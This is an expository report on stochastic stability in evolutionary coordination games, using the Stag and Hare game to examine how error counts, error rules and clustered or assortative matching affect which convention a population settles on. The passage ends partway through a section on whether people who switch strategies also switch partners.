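# Does It Matter Who Meets Whom? Clustered Matching, Networks and Stochastic Stability in Evolutionary Games

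## What is a stochastically stable outcome?

Driving on the left is safe where everyone else drives on the left, and a text editor is more useful when one's colleagues use the same one. Game theorists model such cases as coordination games, in which each person does best by matching what the others do. They call a state in which everyone plays the same strategy a convention. A coordination game has more than one convention, and the usual definitions of equilibrium give no reason to expect one rather than another.

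In evolutionary game theory, a population plays a game repeatedly. People adjust their behaviour to what has worked well, but sometimes make mistakes. On rare occasions, enough mistakes happen together to move the population from one convention to another. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become very rare.

Early models of this kind assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but people mostly meet neighbours, colleagues and others who behave as they do. Whether this matters depends on how the stochastically stable outcome is calculated in the simple case, where all meetings are equally likely.

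### The Stag and Hare game

Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, traces the story to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. With payoffs assigned, it becomes a game with two strategies, Stag and Hare. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
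|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 2 | 3 |

In many versions of the stag hunt, a Hare player earns the same whatever the other player does, but here a Hare player earns a little more when matched with another Hare player.

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, since 4 is more than 2 and 3 is more than 0. The game therefore has two conventions, everyone playing Stag and everyone playing Hare, and anyone who deviates alone from either one earns less. Both are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies. Weidenholzer (2010) notes in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of this literature, that no equilibrium refinement can rule out a strict Nash equilibrium.

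Suppose a share x of a player's opponents play Stag. Stag then earns 4x on average, and Hare earns 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x. The two are equal when x = 3/5, so Stag earns more than Hare only when over 60 per cent of the opponents play Stag.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance favour different conventions in this game. A convention is payoff-dominant if it gives everyone a higher payoff, and Stag does, with 4 against 3. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. Against such an opponent Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 2.5, so Hare is risk-dominant. Equivalently, Hare is the better reply when more than 40 per cent of opponents play it, while Stag needs more than 60 per cent. A player who deviates alone also loses more by leaving Hare than by leaving Stag, 3 against 2.

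### A population that adjusts and errs

In the basic model, a fixed number N of people play the game in every period. Under uniform matching, each person meets each of the others with probability 1/(N − 1). A player's expected payoff then depends only on how many of the others play Stag, and the state of the population is the number of Stag players. With 101 people, there are 102 possible states.

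After play, each person has some chance of revising their strategy. Under the best-reply rule, a person who gets this chance adopts the strategy that gives the highest payoff against what the others are currently doing. The rule is short-sighted because it doesn't forecast what the others will do next. Under imitation, people instead adopt a strategy because those who use it have earned more, which doesn't require knowing the payoff table. With a small probability ε, a person departs from the rule and picks the other strategy. The sources call this a mutation, a mistake or an experiment, and this report calls it an error. Weidenholzer suggests that an error could be a slip, the choice of a newcomer who doesn't know the local custom, or a deliberate trial.

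Without errors, the outcome depends entirely on the initial state. If 70 of the 101 players start on Stag, revision leads everyone to play Stag, but if only 50 do, it leads everyone to play Hare. In both cases, the population then never changes again. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of states from which revision alone is certain to lead to that convention.

Errors remove this dependence on the past. The population follows a Markov process, which is a random process whose next step depends only on the current state. An invariant distribution of such a process assigns probabilities to the states that one more period leaves unchanged. Without errors, the process has infinitely many invariant distributions, because all the probability can be on Stag, all on Hare, or split between them in any proportion. With errors, the population can get from every state to every other. Bergin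 and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, explain that such a process has exactly one invariant distribution and converges to it from any starting point. This distribution also gives the share of time that the population spends in each state over the long run.

When the error probability is ε, the process spends a long-run share μ_ε(s) of its time in state s. The state is stochastically stable if μ_ε(s) converges to a positive number as ε goes to zero with the population size fixed. In a coordination game with two strategies, usually only one convention is stochastically stable.

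Sandholm (2011), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, computed the long-run distribution short of the limit for 100 people playing a version of the game in which Hare earns 2 for certain and Stag earns 3 or nothing. A person who revised chose at random one time in ten and gave a best reply otherwise. The population kept changing at that error rate, but nearly all of the long-run weight fell on states close to the Hare convention, with between 88 and 100 Hare players.

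Three papers built this approach. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm's later survey has the same title), defined stability for a system under continual random shocks and showed that it differs from the older idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which has to withstand a small invasion. Stag and Hare both pass that older test, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied the idea to a finite population with errors in every period, and found that the errors drastically reduce the set of equilibria. The uniform matching model described above is theirs, apart from a detail of the adjustment rule.

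Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, instead modeled a population with a separate group for each role, such as buyers and sellers. In each period, one person from each group plays. Each player knows only a random sample of what happened in recent periods and plays a best reply to it, with occasional mistakes. Young also proved a general theorem on Markov processes with small errors, which made it possible to compute the stable states of many other models.

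### Counting errors

Suppose 101 people all start on Stag, and each has 100 opponents. If 39 people err and switch to Hare, a remaining Stag player faces 61 Stag players and 39 Hare players. Stag earns a total of 244 and Hare would earn 239, so the Stag players stay and those who erred switch back. If 40 people err, a remaining Stag player faces 60 Stag players and 40 Hare players, and both strategies earn 240. People in the model choose at random when strategies tie, so one Stag player may switch to Hare. Every remaining Stag player then strictly prefers Hare, and the whole population can switch to it as people revise their strategies, with no further errors.

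Moving from everyone playing Hare back to everyone playing Stag takes more errors than the reverse. After 59 errors, a Hare player faces 59 Stag players and 41 Hare players, and Hare still has the higher payoff, 241 against 236. The payoffs are equal after 60 errors.

The population needs 40 errors to move from Stag to Hare and 60 to move back. Because people err independently, the chance of leaving Stag in a given stretch of time is of the order ε⁴⁰, and the chance of leaving Hare is of the order ε⁶⁰. Over a long history, the population moves from Stag to Hare about as often as it moves back. The share of time on Stag multiplied by ε⁴⁰ must therefore equal the share on Hare multiplied by ε⁶⁰, up to a factor that does not depend on ε. The ratio of Stag time to Hare time is then of the order ε²⁰, which is 10⁻⁴⁰ at an error probability of one in a hundred and goes to zero as errors become rarer.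 This makes Hare the only stochastically stable convention, although everyone would earn more on Stag.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's rule gives almost the same counts. In their model, people move to the strategy whose users have earned more on average. Weidenholzer, following Sandholm, points out that this is a form of imitation. Someone who compares averages ignores that a Stag player and a Hare player face slightly different sets of opponents, since neither plays against themselves. With 101 people, this raises the two counts to 41 and 61. As long as the averages run over all opponents, it hardly matters whether people imitate or give best replies.

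With more than two conventions, the population may pass through one on its way to another, so comparing single journeys is not enough. The general method, which goes back to the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell, compares trees. A tree for convention X has one arrow leaving each of the other conventions, and following the arrows from any of them leads to X. Each arrow has a resistance, which is the power of ε that determines how likely that move is when ε is small. The resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. As ε goes to zero, the long-run share of X is proportional to ε raised to the lowest resistance of any tree for X, so the stochastically stable conventions are those for which this lowest resistance is smallest. In Stag and Hare, each tree has a single arrow, with resistance 40 for Hare's tree and 60 for Stag's, so Hare is stochastically stable.

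An example with three conventions and invented costs shows the trees at work.

| From | To X | To Y | To Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 5 | 5 |
| **Y** | 3 | – | 4 |
| **Z** | 8 | 3 | – |

The minimum-resistance tree for X runs from Z to Y and from Y to X, with a total resistance of 3 + 3 = 6. The minimum-resistance trees for Y and Z each have a total of 8. X is therefore stochastically stable, even though the direct transition from Z to X has the highest resistance in the table.

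The number of trees grows quickly with the number of conventions. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, found a test that often makes it unnecessary to draw them. It uses two measures of a set of states Ω, which may be a single convention:

- The radius R(Ω) is the smallest number of errors that takes the population out of the basin of attraction of Ω.
- The coradius CR(Ω) is the number of errors that suffices to reach Ω from the worst starting point. For every state outside Ω, find the cheapest path into Ω; the coradius is the largest of these costs.

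If R(Ω) > CR(Ω), every stochastically stable state lies in Ω. The population ends up at a convention that is harder to leave than to reach, even from the state farthest away. For 101 people, R(Hare) = 60 and CR(Hare) = 40, so Hare is stochastically stable. For other population sizes, the two numbers are 3/5 and 2/5 of N − 1, rounded up. Hare is therefore stochastically stable unless the population is so small that rounding makes the two numbers equal. By the same argument, the risk-dominant strategy is selected in every coordination game with two strategies.

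The test is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with three conventions, it fails for X, which has radius 5 and coradius 6, because the path from Z to X with the fewest errors runs through Y and requires 3 + 3 errors. These six errors need not happen together, since the population can move to Y, stay there for any length of time, and move to X later. Ellison's modified coradius CR* therefore subtracts the radius of every convention at which a path stops on the way from the number of errors the path requires. Y has radius 3, so the path from Z to X counts as 6 − 3 = 3. The modified coradius of X is then 3, and X is stable because 5 > 3. The expected wait before the population first reaches Ω is at most of order ε to the power −CR*.

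Young's sampling model leads to the same convention in a different way. Young computed the stable equilibria by finding the path of least resistance from each equilibrium to every other. In games with two players and two strategies, the stable equilibria are essentially the risk-dominant ones, but in larger games stochastic stability and risk dominance differ.

### Errors that depend on what they cost

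The analysis so far treats all errors as equally likely. Bergin and Lipman showed that the stable outcome can change if errors are more common in some states than in others. They argued that if errors come from experimentation, people should experiment less where they already earn a lot. Suppose that people in the basin of the Stag convention err with probability ε² rather than ε. In a population of 101, the 40 errors needed to leave Stag then count as much as 80 errors at the original rate. Leaving Hare still takes 60 errors, so Stag becomes the stable convention.

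Bergin and Lipman analysed a game with the same 60 per cent threshold as the one here. In a large population, the selected convention switches once the error probability in the payoff-dominant convention's basin is ε raised to a power above 3/2, the ratio of 60 to 40. They also proved that, for any long-run distribution the error-free process allows, some set of small error rates brings the population arbitrarily close to it. The set of stable states does not change if error rates differ between states only by a constant factor, for example if people in one state err ten times as often as in another and both rates shrink in proportion.

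The theorem shows that selection always depends on an assumption about errors. Some plausible assumptions still lead to Hare, including the most common alternative to equal error rates.

Errors are uniform if they are equally likely regardless of how much payoff they lose. Under the logit rule, a person chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η is the amount of noise. When η is small, an error that loses a payoff of d has a probability of roughly exp(−d/η). Large mistakes are therefore much rarer than small ones, and the likelihood of a transition depends on the total payoff that people give up along the way rather than on the number of errors.

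With 101 people who revise one at a time, the first person to leave the Stag convention gives up an average of 2 per match. The next already faces one Hare player and gives up 1.95, and so on down to 0.05 for the fortieth. These losses add up to 41. The first person to leave the Hare convention gives up 3, the next 2.95, and so on down to 0.05 for the sixtieth, for a total of 91.5. Hare is again stochastically stable, by a wider margin than before, because leaving it takes more errors and those errors are larger on average.

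The two rules agree because payoffs change linearly with the share of Stag players, as they do whenever people meet in pairs at random. The strategy with the larger basin then also has the larger payoff advantage inside it. Sandholm proved that in this case, in large populations, the risk-dominant strategy is stable under a broad class of error rules, in which the probability of an error depends only on the payoff lost and does not rise with it.

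This result depends on payoffs being linear. Sandholm also examined a game in which Hare earns 2 and Stag earns 7x², where x is again the share of Stag players. (Payoffs can take this shape if, for example, catching a stag takes three hunters, so that both of the others have to cooperate.) The strategies pay equally at about 53 per cent Stag players, so Hare has the slightly larger basin and is stable with uniform errors. With logit errors Stag is stable, because leaving it involves larger payoff losses. The first person to leave Stag gives up 5, while the first to leave Hare gives up only 2. The total loss over all the switches needed to escape, divided by the population size, is about 1.05 for Stag and 0.71 for Hare. Sandholm compares escape from a convention to swimming upstream, where only the distance matters under uniform errors but the strength of the current also matters under logit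 errors.

### Average payoffs and single matches

The calculation in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob also assumes that people respond to payoffs averaged over all possible opponents, as if everybody played everybody else in each period before anyone revised their strategies. People could instead meet one partner, or a few, and respond to what they happened to earn.

Suppose two people in a population of 100 play Stag and the rest play Hare. Averaged over all 99 opponents, a Stag player earns about 0.04 and a Hare player about 2.98, so nobody has a reason to copy Stag. But if each person plays only one match, the two Stag players have a one in 99 chance of meeting. If they meet, they earn 4 each while every Hare player earns 3, and anyone who imitates the more successful strategy switches to Stag. This difference can decide the outcome. Miękisz compares the averaging model with one by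 Robson and Vega-Redondo, in which people imitate after single matches and a sufficiently large population settles on Stag.

Under uniform matching with averaged payoffs, every player faces practically the same mix of opponents, so the same 60 per cent threshold applies to everyone. The rest of the calculation is a count. It therefore makes no difference which 40 people err, whether they live near one another, or whether they ever meet.

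## Why can clustered matching leave the outcome unchanged?

Who meets whom matters once people judge a strategy by the matches they actually played, as in Robson and Vega-Redondo's (1996) *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*. In that model, everyone plays one randomly chosen partner per period, and those who revise adopt the strategy that earned more on average in that period, apart from occasional errors.

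This is the imitation model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob except for the single match, yet it leads to Stag instead of Hare. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021) use the two results to show that predicting a convention requires knowing how people meet as well as their rule of behaviour. Clustering also changes how people meet, but in this model it usually doesn't change the outcome.

### Two errors against five

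A matching is one way to divide the whole population into pairs. Twelve people can pair off in 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 10,395 ways, and under uniform matching all are equally likely.

The average payoffs in a period depend on two numbers, the number of Stag players z and the number of mixed pairs p, in which a Stag player meets a Hare player. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, gives general formulas, which for this game and 12 people become:

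Stag average = 4 − 4p/z

Hare average = 3 − p/(12 − z)

The table gives both averages for the matchings with the fewest and the most mixed pairs.

| Stag players | Fewest mixed pairs: Stag | Fewest mixed pairs: Hare | Most mixed pairs: Stag | Most mixed pairs: Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.91 | 0 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 3.43 | 2.80 | 1.14 | 2 |
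| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2 |

When everyone plays Hare, two errors are enough to move the population away from it. If one person errs, the lone Stag player must meet a Hare player and earns nothing, so nobody copies Stag. If two people err, they meet each other with probability 1/11. They then earn 4 each while everyone else earns 3, and all ten Hare players may switch to Stag at once.

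Suppose everyone plays Stag and a few players switch to Hare by mistake. Hare has its best chance of overtaking Stag when every Hare player meets a Stag player. Each Hare player then earns only 2, but each mixed pair lowers a Stag player's payoff by 4. Four Hare players can at most tie with Stag, at an average of 2. In the version of the model that Miękisz analyses, a tie leaves the population as it is, so four errors are not enough. With five Hare players, the Stag average can fall to 8/7, or 1.14, against 2 for Hare. Hare is also ahead if only three of the five meet Stag players, so it wins in 8,820 of the 10,395 matchings.

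The population therefore needs two errors to leave Hare and five to leave Stag, which makes Stag the stochastically stable convention. Hare's long-run share is of the order ε³. If the same 12 people compared averages over all possible opponents, they would need eight errors to leave Hare and five to leave Stag, and Hare would be stable. Only the number of errors needed to leave Hare differs between the two models, because in the first, two people who err and happen to meet are enough.

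The error counts depend partly on the revision rule. The jump from two Stag players to 12 requires several people to revise in the same period. If only one person could revise at a time, the population would next have three Stag players, and at three, Hare earns more in every matching. Getting past three would take a third error. Leaving Stag would still take five errors, so Stag would remain stable.

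The gap between the two error counts widens as the population grows. Two Stag players who meet always earn 4, however many others there are, so leaving Hare still takes two errors. The population leaves Stag only if Hare players bring the Stag average below 2. Even if every Hare player meets a Stag player, this happens only when Hare players make up more than a third of the population. Robson and Vega-Redondo found that the population reaches the efficient convention relatively fast, as expected when the move takes only two errors. They extended the result to games of common interest, in which one outcome is best for everybody.

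The population does have to be large enough, and how large depends on the payoffs. Miękisz showed that the risk-dominant convention can be stable below a certain size, and that this size can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a Hare player earned 3.9 against a Stag player, instead of 2. In a population of 40, a single Hare player would earn 3.9. One of the 39 Stag players would earn nothing, which would bring their average down to 3.897. One error would then be enough to leave Stag, while leaving Hare would still take two. With these payoffs, Hare is the stable convention in populations of up to 40 people, the two conventions tie from 42 to 80, and Stag is stable from 82 on. (The population has to be even for everyone to have a partner.)

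### Why only the possible matchings count

A matching rule is a probability distribution over matchings, and it may depend on the strategy each person is currently playing. Geographic clustering puts more probability on matchings that pair people who live near each other, and assortative matching puts more on those that pair people who play the same strategy. The support of a rule is the set of matchings that have positive probability under it.

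*Stochastic stability in three-player games* (Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski, 2018) extends Robson and Vega-Redondo's model to groups of three. Its authors note that people might be more likely to meet those who live nearby or are similar to them, but that this would not change the results qualitatively as long as every matching remains possible. They attribute this to keeping the number of players fixed while the probability of errors goes to zero. They don't give a proof, but there is a short one that works for pairs as well as larger groups.

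Let s be the current state, which now records which people play Stag and not just how many, and let s′ be a possible next state. The matching rule first draws a matching m, with probability ρ(m | s). People then earn their payoffs and revise, with or without errors. Write Q_ε(s′ | s, m) for the probability that this second step leads to s′. The probability of the whole transition is a sum over matchings:

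P_ε(s, s′) = Σ_m ρ(m | s) × Q_ε(s′ | s, m)

Only the second factor depends on the error probability ε. It is of the order ε^k if getting from s to s′ takes k errors under matching m, and zero if the transition is impossible under m. For example, the sum might be ρ₁ε² + ρ₂ε⁵ + ρ₃ε⁹, up to constants. When ε is small enough, the first term is larger than the other two combined, even if ρ₁ is tiny. The transition probability is therefore of the order ε², provided that ρ₁ is positive and does not change with ε. In general, the cost of a transition is its lowest cost over all the matchings in the support.

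The tree method identifies the stochastically stable states using only the costs of transitions. If two matching rules have the same support, each transition has the same cost under both, so the rules have the same stochastically stable states. If every matching can occur under a clustered rule, it has the same support as uniform matching, so clustering does not change which conventions are stochastically stable.

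Suppose two people in the population of 12 have just switched from Hare to Stag. Under uniform matching, they meet with probability 1/11. If like usually meets like, they might meet with probability 9/10, and the population then leaves Hare about ten times as often as under uniform matching. If the matching rule tends to keep Stag players apart, they might meet with probability one in a million, and the population then leaves Hare about 90,000 times less often than under uniform matching. The ratio of Hare time to Stag time shrinks like ε³, so it still approaches zero as ε does, even when multiplied by a fixed factor of any size.

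*Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) defines the cost of a transition as the limit of log P_ε / log ε as the error probability ε goes to zero, where P_ε is the probability of the transition. This limit depends on the exponent of ε and not on any constant multiplying it. If Stag players meet only once in a million times, the probability of leaving Hare is roughly ε²/1,000,000, so the cost is 2. But the ratio approaches 2 slowly as errors become rarer. It is 3 when ε is one in a million, and still 2.1 when ε is 10⁻⁶⁰.

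Newton proved a lemma of the same form about a different random draw. In that model, chance selects a group of people who may revise in each period, and they then choose new strategies. The cost of a transition is the lowest cost over all groups with a positive probability of being selected, however often each one is selected. In both cases, a random draw with fixed probabilities is followed by rare errors, and only the support of the draw affects the cost. Because the definition of cost uses probabilities rather than numbers of errors, the argument also covers logit errors, whose cost is the payoff that people give up.

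### When some matchings cannot occur

Removing matchings from the support can reverse the outcome. For example, if Stag players are matched with each other only when there are too few Hare players to pair them with, the number of mixed pairs is always as large as possible, and only the last two columns of the table apply.

If there are two, three or four Stag players among the twelve, they now never meet each other. With seven, two of them have to meet, but Hare still earns more on average, 2 against 1.14. With eight the averages are equal, and Stag earns more only when there are nine. Hare becomes the stable convention because leaving it now takes nine errors instead of two, while leaving Stag still takes five. The number for Stag stays the same because the matching that helps the Hare players most was already possible under uniform matching.

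With eight Stag players and four Hare players, the averages now tie in every period, so the population stays in this mixed state until someone errs. The trees must also include this state, but it does not change the result. The lowest resistance is 5 for Hare, 9 for Stag and 12 for the mixed state.

Such a rule has to respond to what people play. A rule that ignores strategies can exclude almost every matching without changing the outcome in this game. At the extreme, each of the 12 people plays the same partner in every period. Two partners can still both switch to Stag by mistake and earn 4 each, and everyone else can then copy them. Leaving Stag takes five errors, which can occur in five different pairs. These are the same numbers of errors as under uniform matching, so Stag is again stable. The outcome is unchanged because people compare averages for the whole population, so everyone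 can see one pair's success. Full support is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for the outcome to stay the same.

Full support also requires more than a chance for every pair to meet. Six people form 15 possible pairs, and there are also 15 matchings, or ways to divide all six into pairs. The five rounds of a round-robin tournament are five matchings that together include every pair once. If the matching rule picks one of these five at random in each period, any two people meet with probability 1/5, as under uniform matching, but the other ten matchings never occur.

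This restriction is harmless in Stag and Hare. With three players of each kind, all three pairs are mixed in two of the five rounds, the same proportion as under uniform matching. Other restrictions change the number of errors needed to move the population from one strategy to the other, even though every pair can still meet. Under uniform matching, a population of six needs three errors to leave Stag, because three Hare players earn more on average than the three Stag players only if each of them meets a Stag player. Suppose instead that whenever the population is split three and three, the matching rule forms one Stag pair, one Hare pair and one mixed pair. Nine matchings do this, and together they include all 15 pairs. Both strategies then earn 8/3 on average, so leaving Stag takes four errors.

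The extra error makes Stag harder to leave, so the stable convention does not change. But the example shows why the condition has to refer to matchings. The average payoff in a period depends on all the pairs that form at the same time, and knowing that each pair is possible does not tell us which pairs can form together.

### When the probabilities are not fixed

The proof also assumes that the probability of a matching stays the same as errors become rarer. If the earlier rule that keeps Stag players apart switches to uniform matching for one period with probability ε⁴, every matching can occur at every positive error probability. But two Stag players in a population of Hare players then meet only with a probability of order ε⁴. Leaving Hare also takes two errors, so its probability is of order ε² × ε⁴ = ε⁶. Leaving Stag has a probability of order ε⁵, so Hare is stable. If the switch had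 probability ε instead, leaving Hare would have a probability of order ε³, and Stag would be stable.

How fast matching probabilities vanish can therefore decide the outcome, just as Bergin and Lipman found for error probabilities. Whether it is reasonable to hold matching probabilities fixed depends on why people cluster. It is reasonable if people cluster because their villages are far apart, since that distance doesn't depend on how often the villagers make mistakes. But if two strangers meet only because one took a wrong turn, the probability of their meeting may shrink along with the probability of other errors.

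A similar problem arises if the population grows. Two Stag players among N people meet with probability 1/(N − 1), which is constant for a given population but goes to zero as N increases. The number of possible matchings also grows very quickly. Miękisz showed that if the error probability is small but fixed and people revise one at a time, a sufficiently large population mostly plays Hare.

### When people play several rounds before revising

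People may play many matches before they reconsider what to do. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) studies a population that goes through m rounds of random matching in each period and then responds to the average payoffs over all of them. For any finite m, the stable convention is the same as for one round. It does not move gradually toward the result for infinitely many rounds as m grows.

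The outcome can stay the same because, again, it depends only on whether a set of matches is possible, not on how likely it is. If two of 12 people play Stag, the probability that they meet in all ten rounds is 1/11¹⁰, or about one in 26 billion. If they do, they average 4 and the others average 3, just as after a single lucky match, so two errors are still enough to leave Hare. Ellison and colleagues proved that, for imitation rules of this kind with two strategies, the basins of attraction are the same for every finite number of rounds.

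With infinitely many rounds, the two Stag players meet in exactly 1/11 of their matches, so a run of luck can no longer help them. Their average payoff is 4/11, and leaving Hare takes eight errors. A matching rule then affects payoffs through how often people meet, not just which meetings are possible, so the argument about supports does not carry over to models with averaged payoffs.

Robson and Vega-Redondo's result thus comes from letting errors become rare while the number of rounds stays fixed. Ellison and colleagues showed that if the error probability is fixed first and the number of rounds then increases, long-run behaviour instead approaches that of the model with infinitely many rounds, where Hare does better. Unrepresentative matchings are the main cause of transitions only when errors are rare compared with 1/m. The averaging model better describes people who play hundreds of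 matches between revisions, unless their errors are extremely rare.

### When the two conventions tie

If leaving either convention takes the same number of errors, the constants that the proof discards determine how much time the population spends in each. The simplest case is Stag and Hare with four people, where two errors are enough to leave either convention, so both are stochastically stable. The population can leave Hare because the two Stag players may meet each other. It can leave Stag because both Hare players may meet Stag players, which gives Hare an average payoff of 2 and Stag an average payoff of 0.

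Suppose everyone revises in every period, and let q be the probability that like meets like when two people play each strategy. After two errors, a Hare population becomes a Stag population with probability q, and a Stag population becomes a Hare population with probability 1 − q. As errors become rare, the long-run share of time spent at Stag therefore goes to q. Under uniform matching, q is one third, because one of the three possible matchings pairs like with like. If like meets like nine times out of ten, Stag's share is 90 per cent. The set of stable conventions is the same in both cases, but the population usually plays Hare in the first and Stag in the second.

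Geographic clustering has no such effect here. Each of the three matchings contains two of the six possible pairs, and every pair is equally likely to err. Two players who err therefore meet with probability one third on average, however strongly the matching rule favours neighbours, and the share of Stag is also one third.

The tie in a population of four disappears in a population of six, where leaving Stag takes three errors. Kamiński and colleagues found ties in some three-player games that persist however large the population becomes, so the long-run shares can depend on the matching rule in large populations too.

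### When people reply to the whole population

Clustering can also leave the outcome unchanged because people's choices never depend on whom they met. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) considered how societies settle on institutions, such as a standard form of contract or the rules for owning property in a marriage. Society consists of several classes, for example men and women. In each period, people form groups with one member from each class, and each member names the rules they want. If everyone in a group names the same rules, they get the payoffs from those rules. Otherwise they get nothing.

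Young assumed that the probability of a matching reflects geographical and social proximity, and that every matching has a positive probability. This is the condition in the remark by Kamiński and colleagues, but it does not affect what people choose here. Apart from inertia and errors, people name the set of rules that is a best reply to how often each set was named by everyone in the other classes in the previous period, regardless of who their own partner is.

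In Young's example, a couple's property can belong to the woman, to the man or to both. A sole owner gets 5 and the spouse gets 1, while joint owners get 3 each. Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, and the convention is that women own everything. If 25 women err and name joint ownership, a man expects 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from naming it too, and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 from keeping to the convention. He is indifferent, so the population can move to joint ownership. If the women err by naming sole ownership by men instead, 17 errors are enough for the men to prefer it. Moving from joint ownership to sole ownership by women takes 38 errors by men.

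The lowest-resistance tree has a total resistance of 17 + 25 = 42 for joint ownership and 17 + 38 = 55 for either kind of sole ownership, so joint ownership is stable. Conventions that leave one side with very little are easy to upset, because dissatisfied people need little encouragement to try something else. Young proved more generally that the stable institutions are efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for every class. They also come close to maximizing the payoff of the least satisfied class, when payoffs are scaled so that each class gets 1 from its favorite institution.

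None of these numbers depends on who is likely to marry whom. Even if people nearly always married someone from their own village, men in every village would look at the same frequencies for all 100 women. The matching rule determines which couples agree and how much they earn, but those earnings don't affect what anyone names in the next period. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, clustering can change the long-run shares at any positive error probability, and its effect on selection disappears only as that probability approaches zero. In Young's model, clustering doesn't affect how often people choose each set of rules at any error probability, and this would be true even if some matchings were impossible.

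Young thought it absurd to suppose that people in a large society know everyone's behaviour, and showed that the conclusions also hold if each person knows only a sufficiently large random sample of what members of the other classes did. They also hold if errors come in small batches, as when a speech or a news story changes several minds at once. If each event changes five people's minds, a transition that took 25 separate errors takes five events, and the number needed for other transitions falls in about the same proportion. But the samples have to come at random from the whole of each class. If people in each village heard mostly about their own neighbours, people in different villages would respond to different frequencies of behaviour, and clustering would affect their choices through what they hear, though not through whom they marry.

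## When does meeting one's own kind change the outcome?

When people respond to payoffs averaged over many matches, a population of 12 needs eight errors to leave Hare under uniform matching. Two errors are enough if the two people who switch to Stag meet each other in 9/10 of their matches, because they then average 3.6 while the Hare players average 2.98.

Every matching is possible under both rules, but this no longer guarantees the same outcome. The payoffs that people compare now depend on the matching probabilities, so changing those probabilities can change the number of errors needed for a transition.

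### The index of assortativity

Bergstrom (2003), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, used the index of assortativity, r = p − q, to measure how strongly like meets like. Here p is the probability that a Stag player's opponent plays Stag, and q is the probability that a Hare player's opponent plays Stag.

The two probabilities are linked, because every mixed match has one player of each kind. If a share x of the population plays Stag, then x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, combines the two equations to get:

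p = r + (1 − r)x

q = (1 − r)x

If r is the same for every x, it has a simple meaning. With probability r a player meets someone who plays their own strategy, and otherwise they meet a random member of the population. Uniform matching has r = 0, and at r = 1 people only ever meet their own kind. (In a finite population this can only be approximately true, since a lone Stag player has no other Stag player to meet.)

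With the payoffs of Stag and Hare, the averages are:

Stag average = 4r + 4(1 − r)x

Hare average = 3 − (1 − r)x

The two kinds have equal average payoffs when x = (3 − r/(1 − r))/5. This threshold is 60 per cent at r = 0 and falls as r rises. It reaches one half at r = 1/3, where each kind meets its own in two thirds of matches and both average 8/3.

The table shows the thresholds and the resulting error counts for 100 people who copy the strategy with the higher average.

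| r | Stag share at which payoffs are equal | Errors to leave Hare | Errors to leave Stag | Stable convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 40 | Hare |
| 0.2 | 55% | 55 | 45 | Hare |
| 0.4 | 46.7% | 47 | 54 | Stag |
| 0.75 | 0% | very few | nearly 100 | Stag |

At r = 0.75, even a very small group of Stag players earns an average payoff of 3, the same as the Hare players around them. Above that value, the Hare convention can no longer resist a small group of Stag players.

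The same calculation works for any coordination game with two strategies. Let Stag earn a against Stag and b against Hare, and let Hare earn c against Stag and d against Hare. Setting Sobkowicz's expression for the payoff difference to zero and rearranging gives the threshold:

x = [d − b − (a − d) × r/(1 − r)] / (a − b − c + d)

The index appears only in the term with a − d, the difference between the two conventions' payoffs. Assortment therefore lowers the threshold for the strategy whose convention is payoff-dominant. As r grows, the comparison depends less on how each strategy does against the same mix of opponents and more on how it does against itself, where Stag earns 4 and Hare earns 3.

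If Hare is risk-dominant and Stag payoff-dominant, the critical index is L/(L + 2G), where L = (c + d) − (a + b) is Hare's total payoff advantage against one opponent of each kind, and G = a − d is the gain from being in the Stag convention rather than the Hare convention. In the running game, L and G are both 1, so the critical index is 1/3. If a Hare player earned 3 whatever the other player did, L would be 2 and the critical index would be 1/2. If Stag is already risk-dominant, assortment only strengthens its position.

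Logit errors give the same critical value, because the averages still change linearly with x. The first person to leave the Stag convention gives up 2 − r, and the first to leave the Hare convention gives up 3 − 4r. These losses are equal at r = 1/3. Above that value, Stag is favoured because leaving Hare takes fewer errors than leaving Stag, and those errors involve smaller losses.

The index r may also vary with x, for example when people choose partners by reputation. With uniform errors, a large population then settles on Stag if r is above 1/3 when half the population plays each strategy, provided the payoff difference changes sign only once. With logit errors, the values of r at other shares matter too, because they affect how much payoff a player loses with each error.

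### Do people who switch strategies also switch partners?

The threshold formula compares the current earnings of Stag and Hare players, which is the same comparison that imitators make. But people who choose best replies need to know what they would earn after switching, and that depends on whom they would then meet.

Suppose r = 0.4 and half the population plays Stag. A Hare player meets Stag players in 30 per cent of matches and earns 2.7 on average. If partners depend on current strategies, switching to Stag raises this share to 70 per cent, and the player earns 2.8. If the player keeps the same partners after switching, they earn only 1.2.

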